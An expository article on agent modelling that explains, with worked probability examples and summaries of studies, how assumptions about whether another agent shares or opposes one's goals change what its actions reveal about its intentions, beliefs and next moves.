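# How assumptions about other agents' goals change what their actions reveal

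## Agents, goals and what an observed action can show

Agent modelling is the study of how one agent, the observer, can draw conclusions about another, the observed agent, by watching what it does. The observer may be a person or a program. The field belongs to both artificial intelligence and game theory, and its uses range from poker programs to self-driving cars that must anticipate other drivers. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of the field, describes a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the interaction history as input and returns a prediction about that agent. The prediction may concern the agent's next action, or something that nobody can see directly, such as a goal or a belief. Some of the observer's conclusions depend heavily on whether the two agents want the same thing, while others do not depend on it at all,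 as a game with two boxes can show.

Suppose a prize is in the left box or the right box with equal probability. Only the observed agent knows which. The observer has to open one box. The observed agent points left.

If a prize is equally likely to be on the left or the right, a partner who points to the correct side 90% of the time will, on average, produce the following results in 100 rounds. The prize is on the left in 50 rounds, and the partner points left in 45 of them. It is on the right in the other 50, and the partner points left by mistake in 5. The prize is therefore on the left in 45 of the 50 rounds in which the partner points left, so seeing the partner point left raises the probability that the prize is on the left from 0.5 to 0.9. A rival who points to the wrong side 90% of the time points left in 5 of the rounds when the prize is on the left and 45 of the rounds when it is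 on the right, so the same action lowers the probability to 0.1. If the agent points at random, the probability stays at 0.5.

| Observed agent | Points left when the prize is left | Points left when the prize is right | Points left overall | Probability that the prize is left, once the agent has pointed left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Rival | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
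| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three agents point left half the time, so an observer who only counts lefts and rights will get the same tally whichever agent is pointing, however long the record. The tally correctly gives a 0.5 probability that the next action will be left, but it doesn't help the observer find the prize.

The tie is exact because the prize is equally likely to be on either side. If the prize were on the left in 70% of rounds, the partner would point left 66% of the time and the rival 34%, so the tally would help show which of them was pointing. But the observer could use the tally this way only if it already knew the 70% figure and had some idea of how partners and rivals behave.

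### Payoffs, and how goals relate

Game theory gives "partner" and "rival" more precise meanings. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines a normal-form game as a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff function for each agent that assigns a number to every combination of all the agents' actions. In reinforcement learning, the payoff function is called the reward function. Each agent acts according to a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action. When play extends over time, the policy gives those probabilities for each situation.

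Agents have common goals when their payoff functions are identical. In the coordination game below, agent 1 picks the row and agent 2 the column, and each cell lists agent 1's payoff and then agent 2's.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Goals conflict when one agent's gain is another's loss. The extreme case is a zero-sum game, in which the payoffs in every cell add to zero, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors:

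| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Paper | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Scissors | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Mixed-motive games lie between the extremes, with goals that partly agree and partly conflict. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, yet each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

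| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

The two-box game fits the same scheme. Suppose the observer gains 1 by opening the box with the prize and loses 1 by opening the empty one. The partner gets the same payoff as the observer, the rival gets the negative of that payoff, and the random pointer gets 0 either way.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) puts the degree of common interest first among its four dimensions of cooperation problems, because agents with wholly opposed interests have no joint gain to find. The degree of common interest also affects how far agents can believe each other's messages. Wholly opposed interests are rare. If games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 games with two players and two actions each, and the great majority contain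 some common interest. Adding a third player nearly always gives some pair a reason to work together.

Research attention has been less balanced. Dafoe and colleagues estimated that around 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations of multi-agent work went to studies of conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics papers. The older name for agent modelling, "opponent modelling", comes from chess and similar games. Methods developed for those games may assume conflict even when nobody chose that assumption for the problem at hand. Assuming full agreement can also be a mistake. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of a course on cooperation among AI systems, agents with nearly identical ultimate goals can still interact as if their motives were mixed when they have different information.

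Payoffs do not by themselves settle what agents will do, because each agent's best action depends on the others' actions. The usual way to close the gap is the Nash equilibrium: a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In symbols, the policies π form an equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ,

Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

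where Uᵢ is agent i's expected payoff and π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both defect. Rock-Paper-Scissors also has one, in which both choose each move with probability one third. The coordination game has three: both play A, both play B, or both toss a fair coin.

What an observer infers from players' actions depends on whether it assumes they are in equilibrium or working together. Suppose an observer knows the rules of the Prisoner's Dilemma but not the payoffs, and sees both players defect. If it assumes they are pursuing a shared goal, it will conclude that they like mutual defection at least as much as mutual cooperation. This is false, because each player gets −3 from mutual defection and −1 from mutual cooperation. If it assumes equilibrium play, it will conclude only that defecting is at least as good as cooperating when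 the other player defects. This is true, because defecting then gives −3 and cooperating gives −5. In the coordination game, a player who chooses A may not like A any better than B, and may simply expect the other player to choose A.

### How the assumption about goals enters

Bayes' rule puts the two-box arithmetic in general form. Let h be a hypothesis about some hidden property of the agent, such as what it knows about the prize. Let a be the observed action, and g the observer's assumption about how the goals relate. Then

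P(h | a, g) = P(a | h, g) × P(h) / Σ P(a | h′, g) × P(h′),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′. The term P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the action. The term P(a | h, g) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed action if the hypothesis were true. Swapping the partner for the rival changes neither the prior nor the action. It changes the likelihood, and that is enough to turn the answer round: pointing left multiplies the odds on "left" by 9 when a partner does it, divides them by 9 when a rival does it, and leaves them alone when the pointing is random.

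The likelihood comes from the agent's payoffs and expectations. A partner who expects the observer to follow the pointing does best to point at the prize, and a rival with the same expectation does best to point at the empty box. Each does so 90% of the time, and the remaining 10% allows for slips. An observer who knows which agent is which learns as much from the rival's pointing as from the partner's. Expectations matter as much as payoffs here, because a rival who realised this would start bluffing.

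Often the observer does not know whether the agent is a partner or a rival. If it gives probability q to "partner" and 1 − q to "rival", then after the agent points left, the probability that the prize is there is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. At q = 0.5, the pointing gives the observer no information about where the prize is, even though the agent knows. The pointing alone does not change q either, because a partner and a rival are equally likely to point left. The observer can revise q by opening the box. If the prize is where the agent pointed, q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second success raises it to about 0.99, provided the agent does not change its behaviour between trials.

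Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of mistrust*, gave people a task with nearly this structure. On each trial one of two policies, blue or green, was better, with equal probability, and participants saw how many of a news station's five experts endorsed blue. Each expert backed the better policy with probability 0.75 at a helpful station, 0.5 at a random station and 0.25 at an "opposite" station. Participants were not told which station was which, but one who knew should, after seeing four experts endorse blue, be 96% confident in blue if the station was helpful and 4% confident if it was opposite.

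The 123 adults who learned the right answer after every trial came to follow the helpful station, discount the random one and go against the opposite one. They did no better than chance in their first seven trials with the opposite station, but after 28 trials they were almost as accurate with it as with the helpful one. Another 111 people got only noisy feedback. The opposite station misled them at first, so their accuracy was below chance, and by the end they did little more than ignore it. Both groups started out inclined to think a new station was helpful, an assumption that is harmful when feedback is poor.

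These stations had error rates but no interests, so the experiment covers only the step from likelihood to conclusion. Stengelin, Hepach and Haun (2020), in *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, varied the payoffs. They tested 32 pairs of children aged 4 to 8 in rural Namibia. One child saw which of two balls held candy and marked one of the balls with a stick, and the other child then chose a ball. In the cooperative version, both children got candy if the chooser found it. In the competitive version, the chooser got the candy if they found it, and the child who gave the hint got it if they didn't.

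Choosers went against the hint more often in the competitive version than in the cooperative one (p = 0.007). The children giving hints rarely misled anyone in either version, and the difference between versions was not significant. Choosers are unlikely to have learned their mistrust from the hints, since the experimenter revealed no results until four rounds were over. They probably mistrusted the hints because of what they knew about the payoffs, and they missed out on candy whenever they rejected an honest one. However, choosers also rejected almost a third of hints in the cooperative version, and a child may give an honest hint as a trick, expecting a suspicious rival to reject it.

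Children can also judge a person's advice by whether that person's earlier advice was correct. The robotics paper *Would a robot trust you?* describes an experiment by Vanderbilt in which 90 preschoolers watched an adult advise another adult who was looking for a sticker in one of two boxes. Some advisers were helpers, who pointed to the correct box, and others were trickers, who always pointed to the wrong one. The same person then advised the child. The 5-year-olds told helpers from trickers, but the 3- and 4-year-olds did not.

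### Three things an observer may want to know

Albrecht and colleagues list actions, goals and beliefs as the things an agent model may predict, and the two-box game separates them well.

The agent's next action is the easiest thing to estimate, because the observer can estimate it from past actions alone, as fictitious play does by counting them. In the two-box game, the estimate is 0.5 whatever the agent wants.

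The agent's intention, or more fully its payoff function, is harder to infer. Suppose the agent points left and the prize turns out to be on the right. An observer who assumes common goals will conclude that the agent slipped or had wrong information, while one who assumes conflicting goals will conclude that the agent successfully deceived them.

An action can also reveal what the agent believes, including private information, which the agent has and the observer does not. This is often what the observer most wants to learn. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of an investor and an entrepreneur who each know something relevant about a possible business, and who might both invest if they could pool what they know. Without enough common interest, neither can take the other's word. They may have to rely on costly signals, which are actions too hard to fake, such as earning a good grade in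 an arduous course.

An agent's goal and private information are hard to infer together. An observer who knows the agent's goal can infer where the prize is from the pointing, and one who knows where the prize is can infer the goal. An observer who knows neither cannot tell whether the agent is a partner and the prize is on the left, or the agent is a rival and the prize is on the right, because the pointing has a likelihood of 0.9 in both cases.

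Albrecht and Stone write that agents' goals do not affect many methods for predicting actions, because these methods work mainly on observed actions. They say that goals can significantly influence methods for predicting intentions and beliefs, since "an observed action may yield different clues" depending on whether the agents' goals are shared or conflicting. They discuss this only briefly and offer no proof or experiment, but the two-box calculation supports it, at least for simple cases.

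They add in a footnote that one could equally count goals as part of the environment, since the payoff function usually comes with the task description. They treat goals as belonging to the agent to allow for subjective ones, such as a reward that an agent generates for itself. If goals belong to the environment, an observer can read them off the rules, as in chess, where one side's win is the other's loss. But when goals belong to the agent, the rules only suggest what they are, since a parent playing chess with a small child, for example, may be trying to lose.

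The word "many" in their claim about action prediction also matters, because some methods predict actions by first estimating what the agent wants and then working out which action would serve that best. Albrecht and Stone explain the appeal of this approach: observed actions are hard to extend to new situations when the agent's preferences are unknown. But a forecast made this way depends on what the observer assumed about goals. A tally avoids that dependence because it never uses goals, and other ways of predicting the next action do not necessarily avoid it.

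## Predicting actions without modelling goals

Fictitious play predicts an agent's next action by counting its past ones. George Brown proposed it in 1949 as a way for a computer to solve zero-sum games, and published it in 1951. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lecture notes, describes each player as assuming that the other will keep choosing actions in the same proportions as before. Each then plays a best reply, the action with the highest expected payoff against those proportions.

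If the observed agent has chosen action a in n(a) of t rounds, the forecast is

P(next action is a) = n(a) / t.

After one more round, the observer adds (x − old forecast) / (t + 1) to the old forecast, where x is 1 if the agent chose a and 0 otherwise. The rule uses the record of actions and the number of rounds, but not either player's payoffs.

Suppose an agent has played L in 7 of 10 rounds, so the forecast probability of L is 0.7. The game might be a coordination game, in which both players gain 1 if their actions match and lose 1 if they differ. Or it might be matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player gains 1 and the other loses 1 if their actions match, and the reverse happens if they differ.

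| Game | Forecast of L | Observer's expected payoff from L | Observer's expected payoff from R | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.4 | L |
| Matching pennies, observer wins if the actions differ | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.4 | R |
| Matching pennies, observer wins if the actions match | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.4 | L |

The observer uses its own payoffs only to choose a reply, and it never uses the observed agent's payoffs. An observer who wins by matching makes the same forecast and the same reply whether the agent wants to match or to differ.

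### Counting by situation

A single frequency misses any pattern that depends on what happened before. Take an agent that copies the observer's previous move. If the observer alternates between L and R, so does the agent, and the plain count goes on predicting L with probability of about 0.5. The remedy is a separate count for each situation c:

P(a | c) = n(a, c) / n(c),

where n(c) is the number of times the situation has arisen and n(a, c) the number of times the agent then chose a. If c is the observer's previous move, this count predicts the copying agent perfectly once each situation has come up. The situation could also be the last few moves by both players or, in poker, the cards and bets that a player can see. Albrecht and Stone mention a program that predicted a computer user's next command from the previous one.

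The observer still doesn't model payoffs, but now needs much more data. If a situation consists of the last n observations, and each can take m values, there are mⁿ possible situations. Two players with two actions each produce four possible outcomes per round, so a memory of five rounds gives 1,024 situations, most of which the observer won't see for a long time. Some methods therefore look for the shortest history that predicts about as well as a longer one.

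Assumptions about goals can affect a forecast through its starting values. Albrecht and Stone describe a poker program by Ganzfried and Sandholm that initially models its opponent as playing a Nash equilibrium, then shifts the model towards the frequencies it observes. Computing an equilibrium requires the payoffs. Suppose an observer uses this method in the example above, giving the equilibrium the weight of 10 imaginary rounds. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium has each player choosing L half the time, so after 7 Ls in 10 real rounds the forecast probability of L is (5 + 7) / 20, or 0.6. In the coordination game, an observer who expects the equilibrium in which both play L would forecast (10 + 7) / 20, or 0.85.

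The forecasts differ even though the record is the same in both games. The difference shrinks with more data. After 700 Ls in 1,000 rounds, the forecasts are 0.698 and 0.703. The difference may last longer in methods that predict from the most similar past situation, because the observer has to keep deciding what counts as similar. One such method, by Steffens, uses a measure of similarity that depends on the observed agent's goal.

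### Weighing ready-made models

Counting from nothing is slow. In type-based reasoning the observer starts with a list of complete models of behaviour, known as types, each of which gives the probability of every action after any history. It also starts with a prior probability for each type. When the agent chooses action a after history H, the observer updates the probability of each type θ:

P(θ | H, a) ∝ P(a | H, θ) × P(θ | H).

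The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the observer rescales the results to add to 1. The forecast for the next action is the average of the types' forecasts, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose the list has two types with equal priors, one that plays L 70% of the time and one that chooses by tossing a fair coin. After 7 Ls in 10 rounds, the first type has a probability of 0.69, and the forecast probability of L in the next round is 0.69 × 0.7 + 0.31 × 0.5, or about 0.64. The calculation again uses no payoffs, so it would give the same result in any game.

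According to Albrecht and Stone, the main attraction is speed, since a few actions are often enough to identify the right type if that type, or a close match, is on the list. If no listed type is close, the forecasts can be badly wrong, and the probabilities won't reveal the error because they only compare the listed types with each other.

Even if an observer's update rule contains no goals, assumptions about goals can enter through the list of agent types it considers. For example, an observer that expects cooperation might list only two types: a follower, who repeats the observer's last move 90% of the time, and a coin-tosser. The real agent is a rival who does the opposite of the observer's last move 90% of the time. After ten rounds, in nine of which the rival did the opposite, the observer is almost certain that it faces a coin-tosser, so it keeps giving each move a probability of about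 0.5. If the list had included a type that usually does the opposite, the observer would have predicted the rival's moves correctly nine times out of ten.

In *Predicting Plans and Actions in Two-Player Repeated Games*, Mathema, Goodrich and Crandall (2020) used types that include goals. They took these types from the component strategies of S#, a program that learns to cooperate in repeated games, and predicted play in 24 Prisoner's Dilemma games of 51 rounds each. Half the games were between two people and half were between a person and S#. Players could send each other non-binding messages before each move. The better of two prediction methods correctly predicted 89% of S#'s actions and 88% of people's.

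The method also inferred, almost inevitably, that every player intended to maximise its own payoff, because the only type with a different goal, fairness, never applies in this game. Its high accuracy in predicting actions is therefore no evidence that it inferred the human players' goal correctly, and Mathema and colleagues say they had no way to check. Tit-for-tat, which predicts that a player will copy its partner's last move, did nearly as well. Half of the players had repeated one action in more than 75% of rounds, which makes prediction easy. In the less repetitive games, the types did significantly better than the simple rules.

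Using the messages also made predictions less accurate for some people. For those who broke their stated plans about half the time, the method was 68% accurate, compared with 71% when it ignored their messages. For people who rarely broke their stated plans, it was 93% accurate. Predicting an action from a message requires an assumption about the sender's honesty, which depends partly on whether the sender gains from being believed.

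### When both players are learning

A count of an agent's past actions is a good forecast only while the agent keeps behaving as before, which can depend on its goals. For example, say the observer who wins by matching has seen 7 Ls in 10 rounds, and the observed agent also uses fictitious play and has seen the observer play L in 6 of the 10. In the coordination game, both play L from then on, and the observer's forecast of L rises to 0.85 by round 20. In matching pennies, the agent wants to differ, so it switches to R. The observer forecasts L with probabilities 0.70, 0.64, 0.58 and 0.54 in the next four rounds and is wrong each time.

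In the long run, though, the frequencies in matching pennies do settle. This follows from a result that Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* for every zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Such a game has a value v, the highest average payoff that the first player can guarantee and the lowest to which the second can hold it. After t rounds, the first player's best reply to the second's past frequencies would earn at least v, and the second player's best reply to the first's would hold the first to at most v. Both figures approach v as t grows, so neither player could gain much by exploiting the other's past frequencies. The result concerns averages, and individual forecasts can still fail several times in a row, as they do above.

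Monderer and Shapley proved in 1996 that fictitious play also converges in games where all players have the same payoff function. Berger notes in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown had the players update in turn, whereas modern versions have them update simultaneously. Using Brown's order, Berger gives a simple proof of convergence for a large class of games in which a single function rises whenever a player makes a change that benefits itself, as the shared payoff does in common-payoff games.

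Fictitious play does not settle in every game. Lloyd Shapley found the first counterexample in 1964, and *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) gives its simplest form:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to choose the same action as the column player, and the column player wants to choose the action one above the row player's, with 1 following 3. Their interests are not wholly opposed, because both get nothing in three of the cells. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time.

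If both players start with action 1 and each switches only when another action is strictly better, they play (1, 1) once, then (1, 2) for 2 rounds, (2, 2) for 4, (2, 3) for 7, (3, 3) for 12, (3, 1) for 19, (1, 1) for 29 and (1, 2) for 44. Each run is about 1.5 times as long as the one before, so the frequencies never settle. During nearly all of the 29 rounds in which both play 1, the column player's count of the row player's past actions makes 3 look most likely. Ganzfried (2022) simulated the process in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* and saw the same pattern of ever longer runs.

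*On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) analyses this game as the sum of a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game. Every two-player game can be split this way. In each cell, the common-payoff part gives both players the average of their two payoffs, and the zero-sum part gives one player half the difference between the payoffs and the other the negative of that amount. Fictitious play converges in each part alone, by the theorems of Monderer and Shapley and of Robinson, but not in this game, which is their sum.

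When the observed agent is also adapting, the relation between the players' goals affects how accurately a count of its past actions predicts its next one, even though the counting rule ignores goals. Albrecht and Stone's remark that goals leave many action predictors unaffected is therefore true of the calculation but not, in this case, of its accuracy.

### Rules that ignore other players' payoffs

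Perhaps a cleverer rule could avoid Shapley's cycle while still ignoring the other player's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that, for a broad class of rules, none can do so in all games. They call a rule uncoupled if the change in a player's policy depends only on everybody's current policies and on that player's own payoff function. In symbols,

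dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

where x lists all the players' current policies and uᵢ is player i's payoff function. Fictitious play is of this kind, but so are rules that make no attempt to pick good replies.

One of their two proofs uses a game with three players and two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player gets 0 for matching and about 1 for differing. There are two ways to differ, and the exact payoff for one of them can vary slightly. When all the payoffs for differing equal 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose each action half the time.

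If player 3's payoffs change slightly, players 2 and 3 still mix half and half in the new equilibrium, but player 1 must choose its first action with a different probability, y, to keep player 3 indifferent. A rule that leads to equilibrium must therefore keep player 1 at y when the other two mix half and half. Player 1's rule does not use player 3's payoffs, so it must also keep player 1 at y in the original game, where the equilibrium probability is one half. This holds for every y near one half, so in the original game the rule does not move player 1 back towards one half when only player 1's policy has drifted. The same argument applies to players 2 and 3.

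That rules out stability. Near an equilibrium, a table of partial derivatives (the Jacobian matrix) describes how each player's policy responds to small changes in all the policies. The equilibrium is stable in Hart and Mas-Colell's sense only if every eigenvalue of this table has a negative real part. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which measure how each player's policy responds to small changes in that same policy. All three entries are zero, so the eigenvalues sum to zero and cannot all have negative real parts.

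The theorem assumes that time is continuous, that the rule is smooth and involves no chance, and that players respond only to current policies, with no other memory. It also requires the rule to work for a whole family of neighbouring games, each with a single equilibrium. The answer changes when these conditions are relaxed. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell showed that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find an equilibrium in which no policy is randomised, in any game that has one. *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (2014) notes that remembering only one round is not enough to do this in every game, even when the games are limited to two players with three actions each.

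Extra memory also helps in the smooth, continuous setting, though *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) proves that every rule in the class it studies still fails in some game. The search can also be very slow. With n players and two actions each, the number of rounds any uncoupled rule needs to get close to equilibrium grows exponentially with n, according to *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016).

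The theorem does not apply to zero-sum games or common-payoff games, and Hart and Mas-Colell explain why in a footnote. A player who knows its own payoffs and which of these two kinds of game it is in can work out the other player's payoffs, whether or not its rule uses them. Fictitious play succeeds in exactly these cases without using the other player's payoffs, but the choice of game family already limits what those payoffs can be.

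None of this rules out predicting an agent with settled habits. The theorem concerns whether players who are all adjusting to one another reach equilibrium. Predicting play correctly is a separate problem, and the best-known result on it is more encouraging.

### When predictions are bound to become accurate

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied infinitely repeated games in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, which are complete plans for what to do after every possible history, and updates them by Bayes' rule, as in type-based reasoning. If these beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others really use, the player's predictions of future play become accurate in the long run. This part of the result does not depend on anyone's payoffs. If each player also knows its own payoffs and maximises them given its beliefs,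 play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The main assumption is that each player's beliefs are "compatible" with the strategies actually chosen. In the simplest version, which Kalai and Lehrer call a "grain of truth", each player gives some positive probability to the strategy that the other has actually chosen. The more general version requires each player to give positive probability to any event that has a positive probability of happening.

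An observer may never learn to predict an agent well if it gives the agent's true type zero prior probability. Suppose an agent repeats the pattern L, L, R forever, and the observer considers only types that choose at random with fixed probabilities. The observer will settle on giving L a probability of two thirds in every round, and will never do better. Now suppose it considers only two types, the repeating pattern with a prior of 1% and a type that plays L at random two thirds of the time with a prior of 99%. Each complete pattern multiplies the odds in favour of the true type by 6.75, so after 12 rounds its probability is about 95%. A positive prior on the true type is sufficient for learning to predict the agent, but not always necessary. For example, an observer who spreads its beliefs smoothly over every possible bias of a coin gives the coin's exact bias zero probability, but still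 learns to predict the tosses.

The assumption is hard to meet when the other player is also learning, because its strategy then depends on its beliefs about the observer. Albrecht and Stone cite results by Nachbar and by Foster and Young showing that in certain games players cannot hold correct beliefs and also play optimally given those beliefs.

A corollary in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* covers players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. If they start out playing an equilibrium of the game with that uncertainty, they end up playing as if they knew the payoffs, though they may not have learned them. Two kinds of agent with different payoffs can behave in the same way, like the partner and the rival who each point left half the time, and then even a perfect forecaster of their behaviour can't tell them apart.

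### Accuracy and transfer to new situations

The case for estimating an agent's goals before predicting its actions rests largely on how well the predictions carry over to new situations. The human-robot interaction paper *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared a goal-based model with a "black-box" neural network that predicts actions directly, in an experiment with simulated human drivers.

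A robot car drove in the middle of three lanes. Trucks ahead blocked the middle and right lanes, and a human drove behind the robot in the middle or left lane. The robot did best by merging left in front of the human, who would slow down to make room. The goal-based model assumed that the human cared about things like avoiding collisions, staying in lane and making progress, and it learned how much weight to give each. Both models first trained on a human driving alone.

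The goal-based model led the robot to merge in front from the start, because a driver who wants to avoid collisions will brake. The black-box model had been trained on no examples of a human reacting to another car, so the robot waited and merged behind. Further data from mild encounters did not help. Data from the robot's own driving did not help either, because the robot always waited and so never recorded how drivers respond to a car merging in front. The black-box model performed as well only when the researchers supplied examples from the best possible driving policy, and it then needed roughly ten times as much data.

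This was a favourable test for the goal-based model, whose assumptions matched the simulated driver exactly. Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver in eight ways. One "aggressive" driver had its preference reversed, so that it wanted to be just in front of the robot car. The goal-based model predicted that this driver would slow down more than it did. The robot still earned more reward with this model than with the black-box one, because the wrong prediction happened to offset a weakness in the robot's planning, which looked only a few steps ahead. The experiment measured this reward, which did not always reflect how accurate the predictions were. Swamy and colleagues expected black-box models to perform better in general, given enough data of the right kind.

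Goal-based models also tended to do better when trained on the original driver and tested on the altered ones. But some of the altered drivers were slower, which made merging in front of them easier whatever the model predicted.

A predictor can also pick up information about goals without being designed to. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to observe many agents in small grid worlds, each with four objects and one agent at a time, and to predict what an unfamiliar agent would do. The design did not require the network to infer the agents' rewards. When they limited the network's summary of each agent to two numbers, agents that preferred the same object had similar summaries, even when the network was trained only to predict the next action.

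The training population served as a prior. In a simpler test with agents that moved at random, some populations had strong habits and others had weak ones. A network trained on one population predicted members of another less well. A network trained only on cooperative agents might likewise predict a rival poorly, but the experiment included no rivals.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines type-based reasoning with a language model. In its system, ROTE, the language model in effect writes the list of types, as short Python programs that could have produced the observed behaviour, such as "patrol the walls clockwise". ROTE weights the programs by how well they predicted past actions, allowing for occasional errors, and uses the weighted set to predict future actions. The paper compares ROTE with AutoToM, which infers goals and beliefs and predicts from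 those, and with a language model that predicts the next action directly. The table gives each method's accuracy with whichever of three language models worked best for it.

| Behaviour to predict | ROTE | Language model alone | AutoToM (goal-based) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scripted agents in a grid world, about ten actions ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People acting out the same scripts, about ten actions ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% |
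| A simulated household robot, next tool used | 54% | 33% | 5% |

ROTE clearly predicted best, but the results are weaker evidence about goal-based prediction in general. The grid world had six actions, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, and AutoToM did no better than that when predicting people's actions. With two of the three language models, AutoToM scored exactly zero on every task, which looks more like a failure to produce usable answers than a fair test of reasoning about goals. Most of the scripts were also routines such as patrolling, which suited ROTE.

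In a test of transfer, ROTE observed a scripted agent for 20 steps and then predicted its next ten actions in a different grid, using the same programs with the same weights. It was less accurate than in the original grid but still more accurate than the alternatives (p < 0.001). So a model of behaviour that includes no goals can carry over to new surroundings, at least when the agent really is following a routine.

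ROTE did worse when the behaviour had a purpose. Its overall accuracy was close to that of 25 people given a similar prediction task, but people were much better at predicting actions such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. In the household simulator, forcing the programs into a strict script format made predictions significantly worse, and Jha and colleagues suggest that inferring goals may work better there.

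Neither Jha and colleagues nor Rabinowitz and colleagues included a competitive task, and Swamy and colleagues' aggressive driver is only a partial substitute for one. These experiments don't show which approach predicts better when the same task changes from cooperative to competitive. ROTE's scripts, in particular, were never tested on an agent that gained by being unpredictable.

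## Inferring whether an agent is helping, hindering or acting for itself

The same action can help or hinder another agent. Pushing someone towards a door helps them if they want to leave and hinders them if they want to stay. A count of past actions therefore cannot show whether one agent is helping another. To tell, an observer needs some idea of what both agents want.

Inverse planning is a way of inferring an agent's goals, and sometimes beliefs, by working out which of them would make the observed actions sensible. The observer first lists the goals the agent might have and gives each a prior probability. For each goal, the observer then estimates how likely a roughly rational agent with that goal would be to take the observed action in that situation. Finally, the observer uses Bayes' rule to update each goal's probability.

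An observer using type-based reasoning is given the action probabilities for each type. With inverse planning, the observer computes them from the goal and the surroundings, so the same goal can predict different actions in different places.

### Helping and hindering as rewards

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, applied this method to a maze with a flower, a tree and two agents, Small and Large. The observer watches both agents and takes no part. Small wants to reach one of the two objects. Large may also want to reach an object, or it may want to help or hinder Small.

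An agent that wants an object gets a reward for being at or near it, minus the cost of whatever action it takes. A social agent's reward depends on the other agent's:

R_Large(S, a) = w × E[R_Small(S)] − c(a).

Here S is the state of the maze, a is Large's action and c(a) is the cost of that action. E[R_Small(S)] is the reward Large expects Small to get, given Large's view of what Small wants and how it will act. The weight w is positive if Large is helping and negative if it is hindering. Apart from the cost of its actions, Large therefore shares Small's goals when helping and has conflicting goals when hindering. The size of w measures how much Large cares about Small's success relative to its own effort, so an observer could try to estimate both the size and the sign of w.

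Agents choose by a softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(a | S, G) ∝ exp(β × Q(S, a)).

Q(S, a) is the total reward, now and later, that an agent with goal G can expect from taking action a in state S. β sets how consistently the agent picks good actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best action. Ullman and colleagues set β to 2.

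The following simplified example looks only one move ahead. Small stands in the middle of a room, with the flower to its left and the tree to its right. Large is just to the right of Small and can step left (pushing Small left), step right or stay put. Large loses 1 for a step and 0.1 for staying. Small's reward is 1 after a push towards the object it wants, 0 after a push away from it, and 0.5 if Large doesn't push it. The weight w is 2 for a helper and −2 for a hinderer. If Large wants an object for itself, it gets 2 for a step towards the object, 1 for staying and 0 for a step away.

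If Small wants the flower, a helper values stepping left at 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, staying at 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9, and stepping right at 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. With β = 2, the softmax rule gives stepping left a probability of e² / (e² + e^1.8 + e⁰), or 0.51. The table gives the same calculation for each goal, then the result of Bayes' rule if all four goals start out equally likely.

| Large's goal | Chance of pushing left if Small wants the flower | Probability of this goal after the push | Chance of pushing left if Small wants the tree | Probability of this goal after the push |
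|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help Small | 0.51 | 47% | 0.02 | 2% |
| Hinder Small | 0.02 | 2% | 0.51 | 47% |
| Reach the flower | 0.54 | 50% | 0.54 | 50% |
| Reach the tree | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01 | 1% |

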